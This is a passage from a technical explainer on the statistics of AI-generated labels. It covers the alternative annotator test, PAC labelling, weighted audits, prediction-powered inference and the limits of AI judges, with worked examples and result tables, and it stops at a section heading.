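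Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have labelled 100 items. The test first compares Ana with the AI by counting, for each item, how many of the other two people agree with each of them. Whichever has the higher count gets a point, and both get a point for a tie. Dividing each total by the number of items gives ρ_AI and ρ_Ana.

The AI beats Ana if a t-test rejects the hypothesis that

ρ_AI ≤ ρ_Ana − ε.

The margin ε allows for the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for comparisons with crowd workers, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.2 for experts.

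Say the AI agrees better with Ben and Carla on 12 items, Ana agrees better with them on 18, and the other 70 are ties. Then ρ_AI is 0.82 and ρ_Ana is 0.88. The difference is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.055. At the expert margin, the test statistic is

t = (0.06 − 0.2) / 0.055 ≈ −2.6,

and the p-value is about 0.006, so the AI beats Ana even though she agreed with the others slightly more often. At the crowd-worker margin, t is only about −0.7 and the AI doesn't beat her. The choice of margin can therefore decide the result.

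The researchers then repeat the comparison, once with Ben's labels set aside and once with Carla's. Running several tests gives the AI more chances to win by luck, so they apply a stricter standard of significance to the whole set of tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people, so with three people it has to beat two.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, all now outdated: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The table gives the results with a plain prompt. Llama and Mistral couldn't process images, so only the other four models were tested on the last two datasets.

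| Dataset | Task | People | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer young people | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compare two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes/no questions about climate articles | 4 trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
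| CEBaB-A | Judge sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Infer a restaurant review's star rating | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions | 6 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

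At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets, and SummEval became the ninth when the researchers put four labelled examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that even older models could replace a typical labeller on some tasks. Results also varied within the skin lesion dataset, where every model passed for features involving colour, but the models struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A developer who needs several kinds of judgement should test each one separately.

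Passing doesn't guarantee a minimum level of quality, though. On WAX, GPT-4o passed although it matched the majority label only 38% of the time. People chose among 16 relations and agreed with one another on only 33% of comparisons, so an AI labeller didn't have to do very well to match them.

The original test also requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, swap one for the AI's label, and compare agreement among the three labels before and after the swap. The AI passes if they can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%.

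One audit covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The number rose to 95 when each model could use whichever prompt worked best, though this also gave it more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes, the AI label increased agreement, so the AI was probably closer to the consensus than another person from the same group would have been.

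The results still depended heavily on the task. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On restaurant reviews, swapping in a label from any of the 11 text models raised agreement from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79. On a text dataset called Loneliness, even the best AI labeller lowered agreement from 0.90 among humans to 0.61.

Omar and colleagues could check these results against independent reference labels for one dataset, a set of photographs of objects and animals. Individual people labelled the photographs with 94% accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is a strong result, but it covers one fairly simple task. Human labels also won't expose a bias that people and AI share.

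The test also becomes unreliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, an AI labeller that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. About 100 items were often enough. Getting three labels for each would cost $750 at the $2.50 estimated earlier for a generalist's label.

### How AI labels change a study's conclusions

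Labels that are accurate enough individually can still mislead a researcher comparing groups. Suppose two political parties each publish 1,000 sentences about the economy, and 30% of each party's sentences are right-wing. An AI labeller gets 95% of the 2,000 labels right, but all 100 mistakes are sentences from one party that it wrongly labels right-wing. That party then appears to have 40% right-wing sentences and the other 30%, a difference that would be highly significant in a standard test. If the same 100 mistakes had been split equally between the parties, the labels would have shown no difference.

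Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often AI labels change a statistical conclusion. For 37 social science labelling tasks, they wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the reference labels and again with labels from 18 models. The models, from the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, are all now outdated.

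GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the reference labels showed none. Where the reference labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Weighting the two kinds of case equally, the researchers put its rate of wrong conclusions at 31%. The rate for the smallest models was about 50%, close to the 53% that random labels produced.

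Better labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but in one task, some labels with an F1 of 93% still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Labels that passed the alternative annotator test could also give wrong conclusions, because the test doesn't measure whether errors are more common in one of the groups being compared.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these rates. The researchers removed texts on which people disagreed, then treated the remaining labels as correct. Wrong conclusions were also most common when the reference result was close to the usual threshold for significance, where a few changed labels can affect the result. A second group of people labelling the same texts would probably have changed some of those conclusions too. But AI labels also led to wrong conclusions when the reference result was far from the threshold.

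A dishonest researcher can also often get a false finding by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the combinations that Baumann and colleagues tried produced a statistically significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 70%.

How much a small human sample helped depended on how the researchers used it. When they discarded the AI labels and analysed 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate fell to about 10%. The rate stayed at 30% to 38% when they kept the full dataset and replaced only the AI labels for those 100 texts. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, 100 human labels correct at most 1% of the items, so almost all of a systematic error remains.

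Statistical methods can use the human labels to correct the whole estimate. One of these brought false positives down to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, but it raised the chance of missing real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing the two kinds of label. With 1,000 human labels and no AI labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used AI labels. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could reduce the overall rate.

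Baumann and colleagues also varied which texts people labelled, trying random samples, the texts on which the AI reported the least confidence, and texts that a separate model predicted the AI would get wrong. This choice mattered little compared with how the researchers used the human labels, which they mixed with the AI labels, used to correct the estimate, or analysed alone.

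## How a human sample can bound the error of a labelled dataset

In the simplest audit, a developer draws 300 AI labels at random, a person labels the same items, and all 300 pairs of labels match. If p is the share of wrong AI labels in the dataset, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 4.9% at p = 1% and smaller for any higher p, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong. In general, a sample of n labels with no mismatches gives a limit of about 3/n. At the $2.50 estimated earlier for a generalist's label, 300 labels cost $750, whether the dataset has 10,000 items or 10 million.

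It takes many labels to show that the error rate is below a limit close to its true value. A single error in a sample of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, so good labellers often fail a strict audit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will contain no errors only 22% of the time. A sample of 1,000 can contain up to 4 errors and still show that the true rate is below 1%, but the chance of passing rises only to 44%.

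The developer also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the developer keeps drawing fresh samples of 300 until one contains no errors. Each sample has only a 4.9% chance of being clean, but there is a 22% chance that at least one of five will be. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) makes the same point about any audit in which the stopping time depends on the results, and instead uses confidence sequences, which are limits that stay valid whenever the developer stops.

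### Replacing the labels most likely to be wrong

If 12% of the AI labels are wrong and the developer wants at most 5% to be wrong, people have to replace some of them. PAC labelling, a method from *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025), selects which labels to replace and guarantees that the final error rate is within the developer's limit.

The developer first chooses an error limit ε and an acceptable chance of failure α, both 5% here. The AI labeller labels all n items and gives each label an uncertainty score. For any score u, let

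L(u) = (number of wrong AI labels with a score of u or less) / n.

This would be the error rate of the finished dataset if people labelled everything with a score above u. It cannot fall as u rises, because a higher cutoff keeps more AI labels.

The developer doesn't know L(u) but can bound it by having people label an audit sample. From that sample, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on L(u) for every score in the dataset, and each bound is at least as high as the true value with probability 1 − α. The threshold is the lowest score at which the bound exceeds ε. People then label every item that scores at or above the threshold, and the remaining items keep their AI labels. With probability at least 1 − α, the finished dataset has an error rate of at most ε.

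To see why, let u* be the lowest score at which L(u) exceeds ε. The dataset can break the limit only if the threshold is above u*. That requires the bound calculated at u* to be ε or less, and therefore below L(u*), which happens with probability at most α. The developer calculates thousands of bounds and others may fail too, but the guarantee depends only on this one.

The argument doesn't depend on how the AI labeller works. Candès and colleagues treat the items, the AI labels, the scores and the correct labels as fixed, so the only randomness is in the draw of the audit sample, which the developer controls. Even if the AI labeller marks every sarcastic threat as harmless, a random sample will tend to include those mistakes in proportion to their number. The proof does assume that the human labels are correct, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that one human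 label per item generally can't establish accuracy if the human labellers' reliability is unknown.

### A worked example

Take 10,000 items, a 5% error limit, 95% confidence and 500 items audited at random. If k of the audited AI labels are wrong and have a score of u or less, the normal approximation gives the bound

k/500 + 1.645 × √[(k/500)(1 − k/500)/500].

For k = 18 this is 3.6% + 1.37% = 4.97%, which is within the limit. For k = 19 it is 3.8% + 1.41% = 5.21%, which exceeds it. The developer can therefore sort the audited items from least to most uncertain and set the threshold at the score of the 19th error.

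Suppose the audit finds 60 errors, spread as follows.

| Uncertainty | Items in dataset | Items audited | Errors found | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2,000 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Second fifth | 2,000 | 100 | 5 | 7 |
| Middle fifth | 2,000 | 100 | 9 | 16 |
| Fourth fifth | 2,000 | 100 | 16 | 32 |
| Highest fifth | 2,000 | 100 | 28 | 60 |

The 19th error comes at about the 319th of the 500 audited items, so people label the most uncertain 36% of the dataset, some of which they have already audited. The audited items below the threshold bring the total to about 3,940 human labels. At $2.50 each, they cost $9,850, compared with $25,000 for labelling everything.

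With a better AI labeller, the developer may need only the audit. If 3% of the AI labels were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about 15 errors, and usually fewer than 19. The developer could then keep every AI label and pay for only the 500 human labels in the sample.

If the uncertainty scores are poor, people have to label more items, but the guarantee is just as strong. If the 60 errors were spread evenly across all scores, the 19th would come at about the 158th audited item, and people would have to label about 7,000 items. Scores can even be misleading. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a dataset of 400,000 labelled documents with frequent, systematic errors. A model trained on those labels learned the mistakes and gave the wrong labels high confidence.

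The normal approximation allows slightly too many errors. It allows up to 18 in a random sample of 500, but if exactly 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample would contain 18 or fewer errors about 9% of the time, not 5%. An exact binomial calculation allows only 16. Candès and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments with a 5% limit. The 95th percentile of the error rate across runs was between 5.1% and 5.9% with the normal approximation, and between 3.8% and 4.7% with a stricter bound that is valid at any sample size.

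### Savings in experiments

Candès and colleagues tested the stricter version on datasets that already had human labels, with 1,000 runs on each. GPT-4o generated both the labels and the confidence scores for the three text datasets. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, labelled the two sets of photographs. The table compares PAC labelling with a simple rule that sends every item with an uncertainty score of at least 10% to human labellers.

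| Dataset | AI labels wrong | PAC labelling: items that people skip | PAC labelling: error rate, 95th percentile | Simple rule: items that people skip | Simple rule: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
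| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% | 60.3% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet v2 | 35.3% | 39.1% | 4.7% | 46.1% | 4.3% |

The simple rule did better on three datasets and exceeded the 5% limit on the other two. A developer without human labels couldn't have known which result to expect.

The savings on text were modest, and the AI's error rate explains only part of this. GPT-4o's error rate on misinformation was about the same as ResNet-152's on ImageNet, yet people could skip only 18% of the misinformation items, compared with 60% of the ImageNet images. ResNet's scores separated right labels from wrong ones much better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did. Both models are outdated, and a current model that made fewer mistakes would probably leave people much less to label.

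Combining models can also produce better scores. On the political bias dataset, PAC labelling saved 14% of the human labels with GPT-4o and 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Candès and colleagues then trained a new uncertainty score and a router that chose between the two models' labels for each article. The saving rose to 42%, although training the router required its own small set of human-labelled articles.

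*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tested other rules on four labelling problems from earlier work, including work by Candès and colleagues. Error rates generally stayed close to the target, but the rule that saved the most human work somewhat exceeded it on ImageNet.

### Auditing hard cases more heavily

As the first section showed, an audit can sample hard cases more heavily as long as every item has a known chance of selection. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 AI labels are for hard cases and the other 8,000 are confident labels. If 500 of the hard cases and 80 of the confident labels are wrong, the true error rate is 5.8%. The developer gives each hard case a 15% chance of selection and each confident label a 2.5% chance. The audit will then contain about 300 hard cases, of which about 75 are wrong, and about 200 confident labels, of which about 2 are wrong. Dividing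 these 77 errors by the 500 audited labels would give an error rate of 15.4%, which is far too high.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. If an item's chance of selection is π, an error found there counts as 1/π errors in the dataset. Each hard-case error counts as 1/0.15 = 6.67 errors and each confident error as 1/0.025 = 40, so the estimate is

75 × 6.67 + 2 × 40 = 580 errors, or 5.8%.

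The estimate is unbiased because each wrong label has a chance π of adding 1/π, so it adds 1 on average. The standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for an equal-chance audit of the same size. An equal-chance audit would need about 890 labels to match that precision.

A very small chance of selection can be almost as bad as none. If each confident label had a 0.1% chance, the audit would usually find none of the 80 errors, and the estimate would be about 5%, as if nobody had checked those labels. About 8% of the time, the audit would find at least one error. Each error found would count as 1,000, so a single one would raise the estimate to about 15%. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) divides by the total of the weights in the sample instead of the size of the dataset, which reduces the variation caused by such large weights but adds a little bias.

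The same weights work in PAC labelling, but heavy auditing of the hardest items is less useful there. People will label those items anyway, so auditing them does little to tighten the error bound on the AI labels that remain. The audit should include plenty of items around and below the likely threshold.

A developer can also adjust each item's chance of selection during the audit. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses earlier human labels to find which items are worth checking next. It doesn't assume that the AI judges are unbiased or make independent mistakes, but the developer has to know these chances.

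*Governance by Evidence* (2025), a study of decision-tree models that use legally regulated data, shows how much a weighted audit can change a result. A reviewer who couldn't see the AI labels checked 1,000 of 19,405 records, with each record weighted in proportion to the size of its group. The resulting correction cut the AI's count of one kind of regulated use to about 42% of its original value.

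Weighting corrects only for how items enter the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a model's risk score to sample rare harmful content more heavily, then weights the results so that the oversampling doesn't inflate the estimate. A language model labels the sampled items, so any bias in its labels remains in the estimate.

### Adding a stronger AI labeller

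PAC labelling gives each item either an AI label or a human one. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle option. Two thresholds divide the items by uncertainty score, so that a fast model labels those with low scores, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. The developer calculates an upper bound on the error rate for each pair of thresholds and picks the cheapest pair whose bound is within the limit.

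The table shows the average saving at a 5% error limit, compared with having humans label every item. Both models were small versions of Qwen3, one fast and one built for reasoning.

| Dataset | HyPAC | Fast model and people | Reasoning model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 49.4% | 49.0% | 40.7% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 78.5% | 70.9% | 67.2% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-L5) | 72.6% | 63.0% | 43.5% |
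| Logic puzzles (Zebra-Logic) | 46.1% | 43.8% | 45.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 86.5% | 62.1% | 75.3% |

These savings depend on an unrealistically low price for human labour. Zeng and colleagues counted one human label as 32,768 tokens, the most a model could write for one item. At the price of Claude Haiku 5.5, that is less than two cents. If a human label costs $2.50, almost all the money goes to people, and a developer may as well run the stronger model on every item.

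The figures also leave out the human labels that set the thresholds. On MATH-500, the method needed human labels for about 270 of the 300 problems in its calibration sample, and the 78.5% saving applies only to the other 200 problems. Across all 500, the saving would be less than half as large. In a dataset of 100,000 items, the same 270 labels would barely reduce the saving.

Zeng and colleagues' proof assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, although they describe the guarantee as holding for any pair of models. On MMLU-Redux, the two models' overall accuracies were 81.6% and 79.8%, so the fast model could easily have been better on some groups of items.

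The second threshold creates another difficulty because the guarantee no longer depends on the bound at a single borderline score. Many pairs of thresholds are borderline, and a search for the cheapest pair may pick one whose bound happens to be too low. The proof doesn't seem to allow for this. Average errors stayed below 5% in the experiments, but an average can't show whether 95% of runs met the limit. A developer could check the chosen pair on a fresh random sample.

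### Limiting errors among the accepted AI labels

Under PAC labelling, correct human labels can offset a high error rate among the AI labels. For example, if AI labels make up 60% of a dataset and 8% of them are wrong, while the human labels are all correct, the overall error rate is 4.8%. A developer who trains on the AI labels alone would still have an 8% error rate in the training data.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit the error rate among accepted AI labels instead. Suppose people audit 1,000 labels and find 100 wrong, and 10,000 other labels remain. About 1,000 of those should be wrong. If 20 of the 100 known errors score below a cutoff, about 20% of the remaining errors, or 200, should score below it too. If 5,000 of the remaining labels are below the cutoff, about 4% of them are wrong, and a developer with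 a 5% target can accept them all. The method chooses the highest cutoff that meets the target. People need to label the rejected items only if the developer wants to keep them.

With a 10% target, the method accepted 80% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to the exam questions in MMLU. It accepted only 21% of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's answers to medical questions. As with PAC labelling, the choice of uncertainty score had a large effect. At a 5% target on ImageNet, the method accepted 64% of the correct labels with one score and only 12% with another, although both met the target.

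The guarantee covers the average over many audits, with no safety margin for any single audit. On MMLU, with 1,000 audited labels and a 10% target, the actual error rate exceeded the target in 48% of runs. Most of the overshoots were small, and the error rate stayed below 11.4% in 90% of runs. With only 100 audited labels, that 90% limit rose to 13.9%. Selective auto-labelling therefore doesn't provide a quality floor, which would have to hold with a stated probability in a single run.

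An audit sample with no errors can also lead the method to accept too many answers. One model solved all but one of 164 programming problems. In runs where the 100 audited problems didn't include the one it got wrong, the method accepted the other 64 answers, of which one (1.6%) was wrong. The target was 1%, but finding no errors in 100 audited answers can rule out only error rates above about 3%.

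### What an overall limit can hide

A 5% error limit on a whole dataset allows a group that makes up 5% of it to be entirely wrong, as long as everything else is right. In the worked example, if 300 of the 10,000 messages concerned self-harm and the AI labeller got all of them wrong with high confidence, the audit sample would contain about 15 of these errors. If the other labels were all correct, the AI labels would pass the audit about four times in five, and the developer would keep nearly all 300 wrong labels.

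Huang and colleagues saw a milder version of this with Qwen3-32B on MMLU. The overall error rate met the 10% target, but the error rate on machine learning questions exceeded it. Running the method separately on each subject brought all three subjects they examined within the target.

Setting a separate error limit for each group takes more human labels. A sample of 59 with no errors shows with 95% confidence that at most 5% of one group is wrong, so ten groups would take 590 labels. For all ten limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each group needs about 104 labels with no errors, or 1,040 in total. At $2.50 per label, ten groups would cost $2,600, which is affordable, but a thousand groups would cost too much.

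This works only if the developer can tell which items belong to each group. Subjects are easy to separate, but finding every message about self-harm may be as hard as labelling them correctly. If 1% of messages concern self-harm and the developer has no way to pick them out, they would need to draw about 5,900 messages at random to find 59. A rough keyword search or a model's risk score can reduce that number. Messages that the search or score misses still need some chance of being selected, because those may be the ones that the AI labeller gets wrong.

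### When new data arrive

The PAC labelling guarantee covers only the fixed set of items from which the developer drew the audit sample, not later items such as next month's messages. HyPAC and selective auto-labelling cover new items, but only if those items come from the same source and in the same mix as the audited ones.

Both research teams tested what happens when this assumption fails. They set their thresholds on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labelled photographs with altered brightness. Selective auto-labelling had error rates of 5.6% to 5.9%, slightly over its 5% target. HyPAC's error rate stayed below 5% on average, but its saving fell from 41% to 21% as the alteration became stronger. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because both methods benefit when a model becomes less certain about unfamiliar images and more of them go to people. If the AI labeller confidently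 marked a new kind of sarcastic threat as harmless, the threat would not be sent to a person.

The alternative is to keep auditing. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, developed a method for pathologists who label cells on microscope slides. They divided one slide of more than 100,000 cells into 206 regions and found that the mix of cell types and the reliability of the model's scores changed from region to region, sometimes abruptly, so a threshold set on the first few regions could fail on later ones.

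In one method for labelling cell types, the model lists the plausible types for each cell and accepts its own label only if the list has no more than one entry. An expert labels a random 10% of each batch, and the method uses the results to lengthen or shorten the lists in the next batch. In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, the cumulative error rate stayed below the 10% target, and up to 70% of cells needed no expert label. The method can also enforce a separate error limit for each true cell type, which protects rare types.

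The guarantee holds however the data change, but only for the long-run total. If the model suddenly fails on one region, the expert's labels will make it accept labels less readily in the next region, but the wrong labels already accepted will stay in the dataset unless someone checks them.

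## How human anchors correct averages and model scores

A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot answers correctly needs only the pass rate, and can tolerate wrong AI labels if the errors don't distort it. Suppose an AI judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. The developer draws another 200 answers at random from the same source as an anchor set, which both the judge and people label. The judge passes 71% of the anchors and people pass 63%, so the judge's pass rate seems about 8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 62%. Here the anchors supply the correction itself, whereas Xu and colleagues used anchors to decide whether to switch a bias correction on.

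Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its name and a general theory. If N items have only an AI label f, and n anchors have both an AI label and a human label y, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average of f over the N items) + (average of y − f over the n anchors).

The second term estimates the judge's bias. If the anchors are drawn at random, that estimate is right on average, so the whole estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Survey statisticians have long called this formula the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

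The variance of the estimate also has two parts:

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

With 10,000 AI labels the first part is tiny, so the precision depends mostly on how much the human and AI labels differ on the anchors. In the example they disagree on 28 of the 200 anchors, or 14%. The judge passed 22 answers that people failed, and failed 6 that people passed. The variance of y − f is therefore 0.14 − 0.08² = 0.1336, and the standard error is

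√(0.70 × 0.30/10,000 + 0.1336/200) = 2.6 percentage points.

The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.63 × 0.37/200) = 3.4 points, and it would take about 340 of them to reach 2.6. Using the judge therefore saves about 140 human labels, or $350 at the $2.50 per label estimated earlier. The corrected estimate has a 95% interval of 57% to 67%. Without the correction, the developer would have wrongly reported 70%, with an interval of about one point either way.

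About 1,400 of the 10,000 verdicts are still wrong, and the correction doesn't show which. It fixes the average without improving the dataset.

### How much weight to give the judge

The correction can also make an estimate less precise than the human labels alone. If a model gets 95% of answers right, the variance of a human label is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If an unbiased judge disagrees with people on 6% of answers, the difference between the human label and the judge's, y − f, has a variance of 0.06. With 200 anchors, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for the corrected estimate and 1.5 for the human labels alone.

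The remedy is to mix the two estimates, with weight λ on the corrected one and 1 − λ on the human average. The best weight is

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)],

which falls towards zero when the judge's verdicts say little about the human ones. With this weight, the mixture never has a higher variance than the human labels alone. In the first example λ is about 0.73, the estimate moves to 62.3%, and the standard error falls to 2.5 points, as if there were about 380 human labels. The developer has to estimate λ from the anchors, so a very small anchor set won't quite achieve this.

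### Judging a model that is better than the judge

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as mistakes and wrong answers as correct. It therefore scores A at 95% and B at 90%, although the true scores are 85% and 90%.

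Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such a judge reverses the whole ranking if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Real models don't meet this condition exactly, but the problem remains. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B to grade the ten best models of July 2024 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the resulting ranking was badly out of order, although Llama was 79% accurate.

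Anchors remove this bias, but Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how many human labels the judge can save. Let ρ be the correlation between human and AI verdicts. Using the judge is then equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

no matter how many AI labels the developer buys. Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so the multiplier is at most 2. The result covers every unbiased estimate that uses yes/no verdicts and randomly drawn anchors, without modelling how verdicts depend on the content of each item.

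A small example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge catches x of the wrong answers, it misses 100 − x. Its other x mistakes must be right answers that it failed. So half of the judge's failing verdicts are wrong, whatever x is.

At best, the judge fails all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Every answer it passes is then right, so the only uncertainty left is in the 20% it fails. The variance left for human labels to resolve is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Without the judge it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is 1.8 times as large. As the model's score rises towards 100%, this best-case ratio approaches 2.

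Other judges with 100 mistakes are worth less. The table assumes the best weight and an unlimited supply of AI labels.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Agreement with people | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 100 right answers | 90% | 360 |
| Fails 50 right answers, passes 50 wrong ones | 90% | 249 |
| Passes 100 wrong answers | 90% | 200 |

The last judge passes every answer, so it adds no information, yet it agrees with people as often as the first. Low bias doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful either. A judge that failed a random 10% of answers would have the right pass rate and agree with people 82% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

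Measured gains have been smaller than the limit. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers below 2, often well below, except when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the multiplier with GPT-4 as the judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. In the earlier studies of AI judges they reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded 50%. All these models are outdated, but the theorem still applies to new ones because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model it is judging.

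### When the limit does not apply

The theorem doesn't cover the example at the start of this section, because the judge agrees with people on 86% of answers while the model passes only about 62%. Dorner and colleagues have a more general version that does. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, the multiplier can't exceed 2/ε. Here ε is about 0.37, so the limit is more than 5. The actual multiplier was 1.9 with the best weight, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee a large saving.

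A developer can improve the odds by making the judge's task easier than the model's, for example by giving the judge an expert's answer for comparison. Testing a small, cheap model with a much stronger judge also helps. Many commercial products can use this approach because the best available model is too expensive to run in the product but affordable as a judge.

Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helps somewhat. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, and the gain rose for every model they evaluated. For the stronger Claude 3.5, it stayed below 2, as their theorem for probabilities predicts. For Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, it slightly exceeded 2.

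Another option is to make assumptions about how often the judge is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate, and can treat regions of the data separately when the judge's reliability varies between them. Constraints on those rates can replace some human labels, but only if the constraints are correct.

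### Choosing which anchors to label

Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes that the developer draws anchors with equal chances. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead have people label more of the items on which the AI is likely to be wrong. With π again standing for an item's chance of selection, the estimate is the average over all n items of

f + (y − f)/π if a person labelled the item, and f if not.

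This applies inverse-probability weighting to the judge's errors, so the estimate stays unbiased. Its variance is

(1/n) × {Var(y) + E[(y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]}.

For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when π, the chance of selecting an item for human labelling, is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, √E[(y − f)² | x]. For yes/no labels, this is the square root of the chance that the AI label is wrong, so an item whose AI label is ten times as likely to be wrong should have only about three times the chance of selection.

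Suppose the judge is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 answers and gets half of those wrong. It is confident about the other 8,000 and gets 5% of them wrong. The overall error rate is again 14%, and the developer can afford about 200 human labels.

| Chance of selection | Unsure items labelled | Confident items labelled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all items | 40 | 160 | 2.7 points |
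| Proportional to the chance of error | 143 | 57 | 2.7 points |
| Proportional to its square root | 88 | 112 | 2.3 points |
| Half equal, half proportional | 91 | 109 | 2.3 points |

The first row is slightly above the earlier 2.6 because the number of labels now varies at random. Sampling in strict proportion to the chance of error brings no gain, because the few confident errors that turn up get very large weights. Either of the last two rules makes 200 labels as useful as about 270.

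Zrnic and Candès use a mixture like the last row. For two classes, their uncertainty score is twice the model's predicted probability of being wrong, and they blend the resulting rule with equal-chance sampling. They tune the blend on past labelled data if they have any. The equal-chance part also protects against misleading scores. If half of the budget is spread evenly, every item keeps at least half the chance it would have under equal sampling, so the variance can at most roughly double.

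In a second version of the method, the developer goes through the items one at a time and retrains the predictor as human labels arrive. This suits a developer who starts without a good AI labeller. The confidence intervals remain valid in large samples if the predictor and the sampling rule stabilize.

On data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, Zrnic and Candès report that their approach can need over 80% fewer human labels than classical methods. Those methods use no AI, so the reduction combines the gain from prediction with the gain from choosing anchors. The tasks also differ from grading a frontier model. Dorner and colleagues tested a related method that divides items into groups and corrects each group separately. For frontier models, it rarely beat ordinary sampling within the same groups by more than a factor of two.

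### Ranking search results with 30 to 100 human labels

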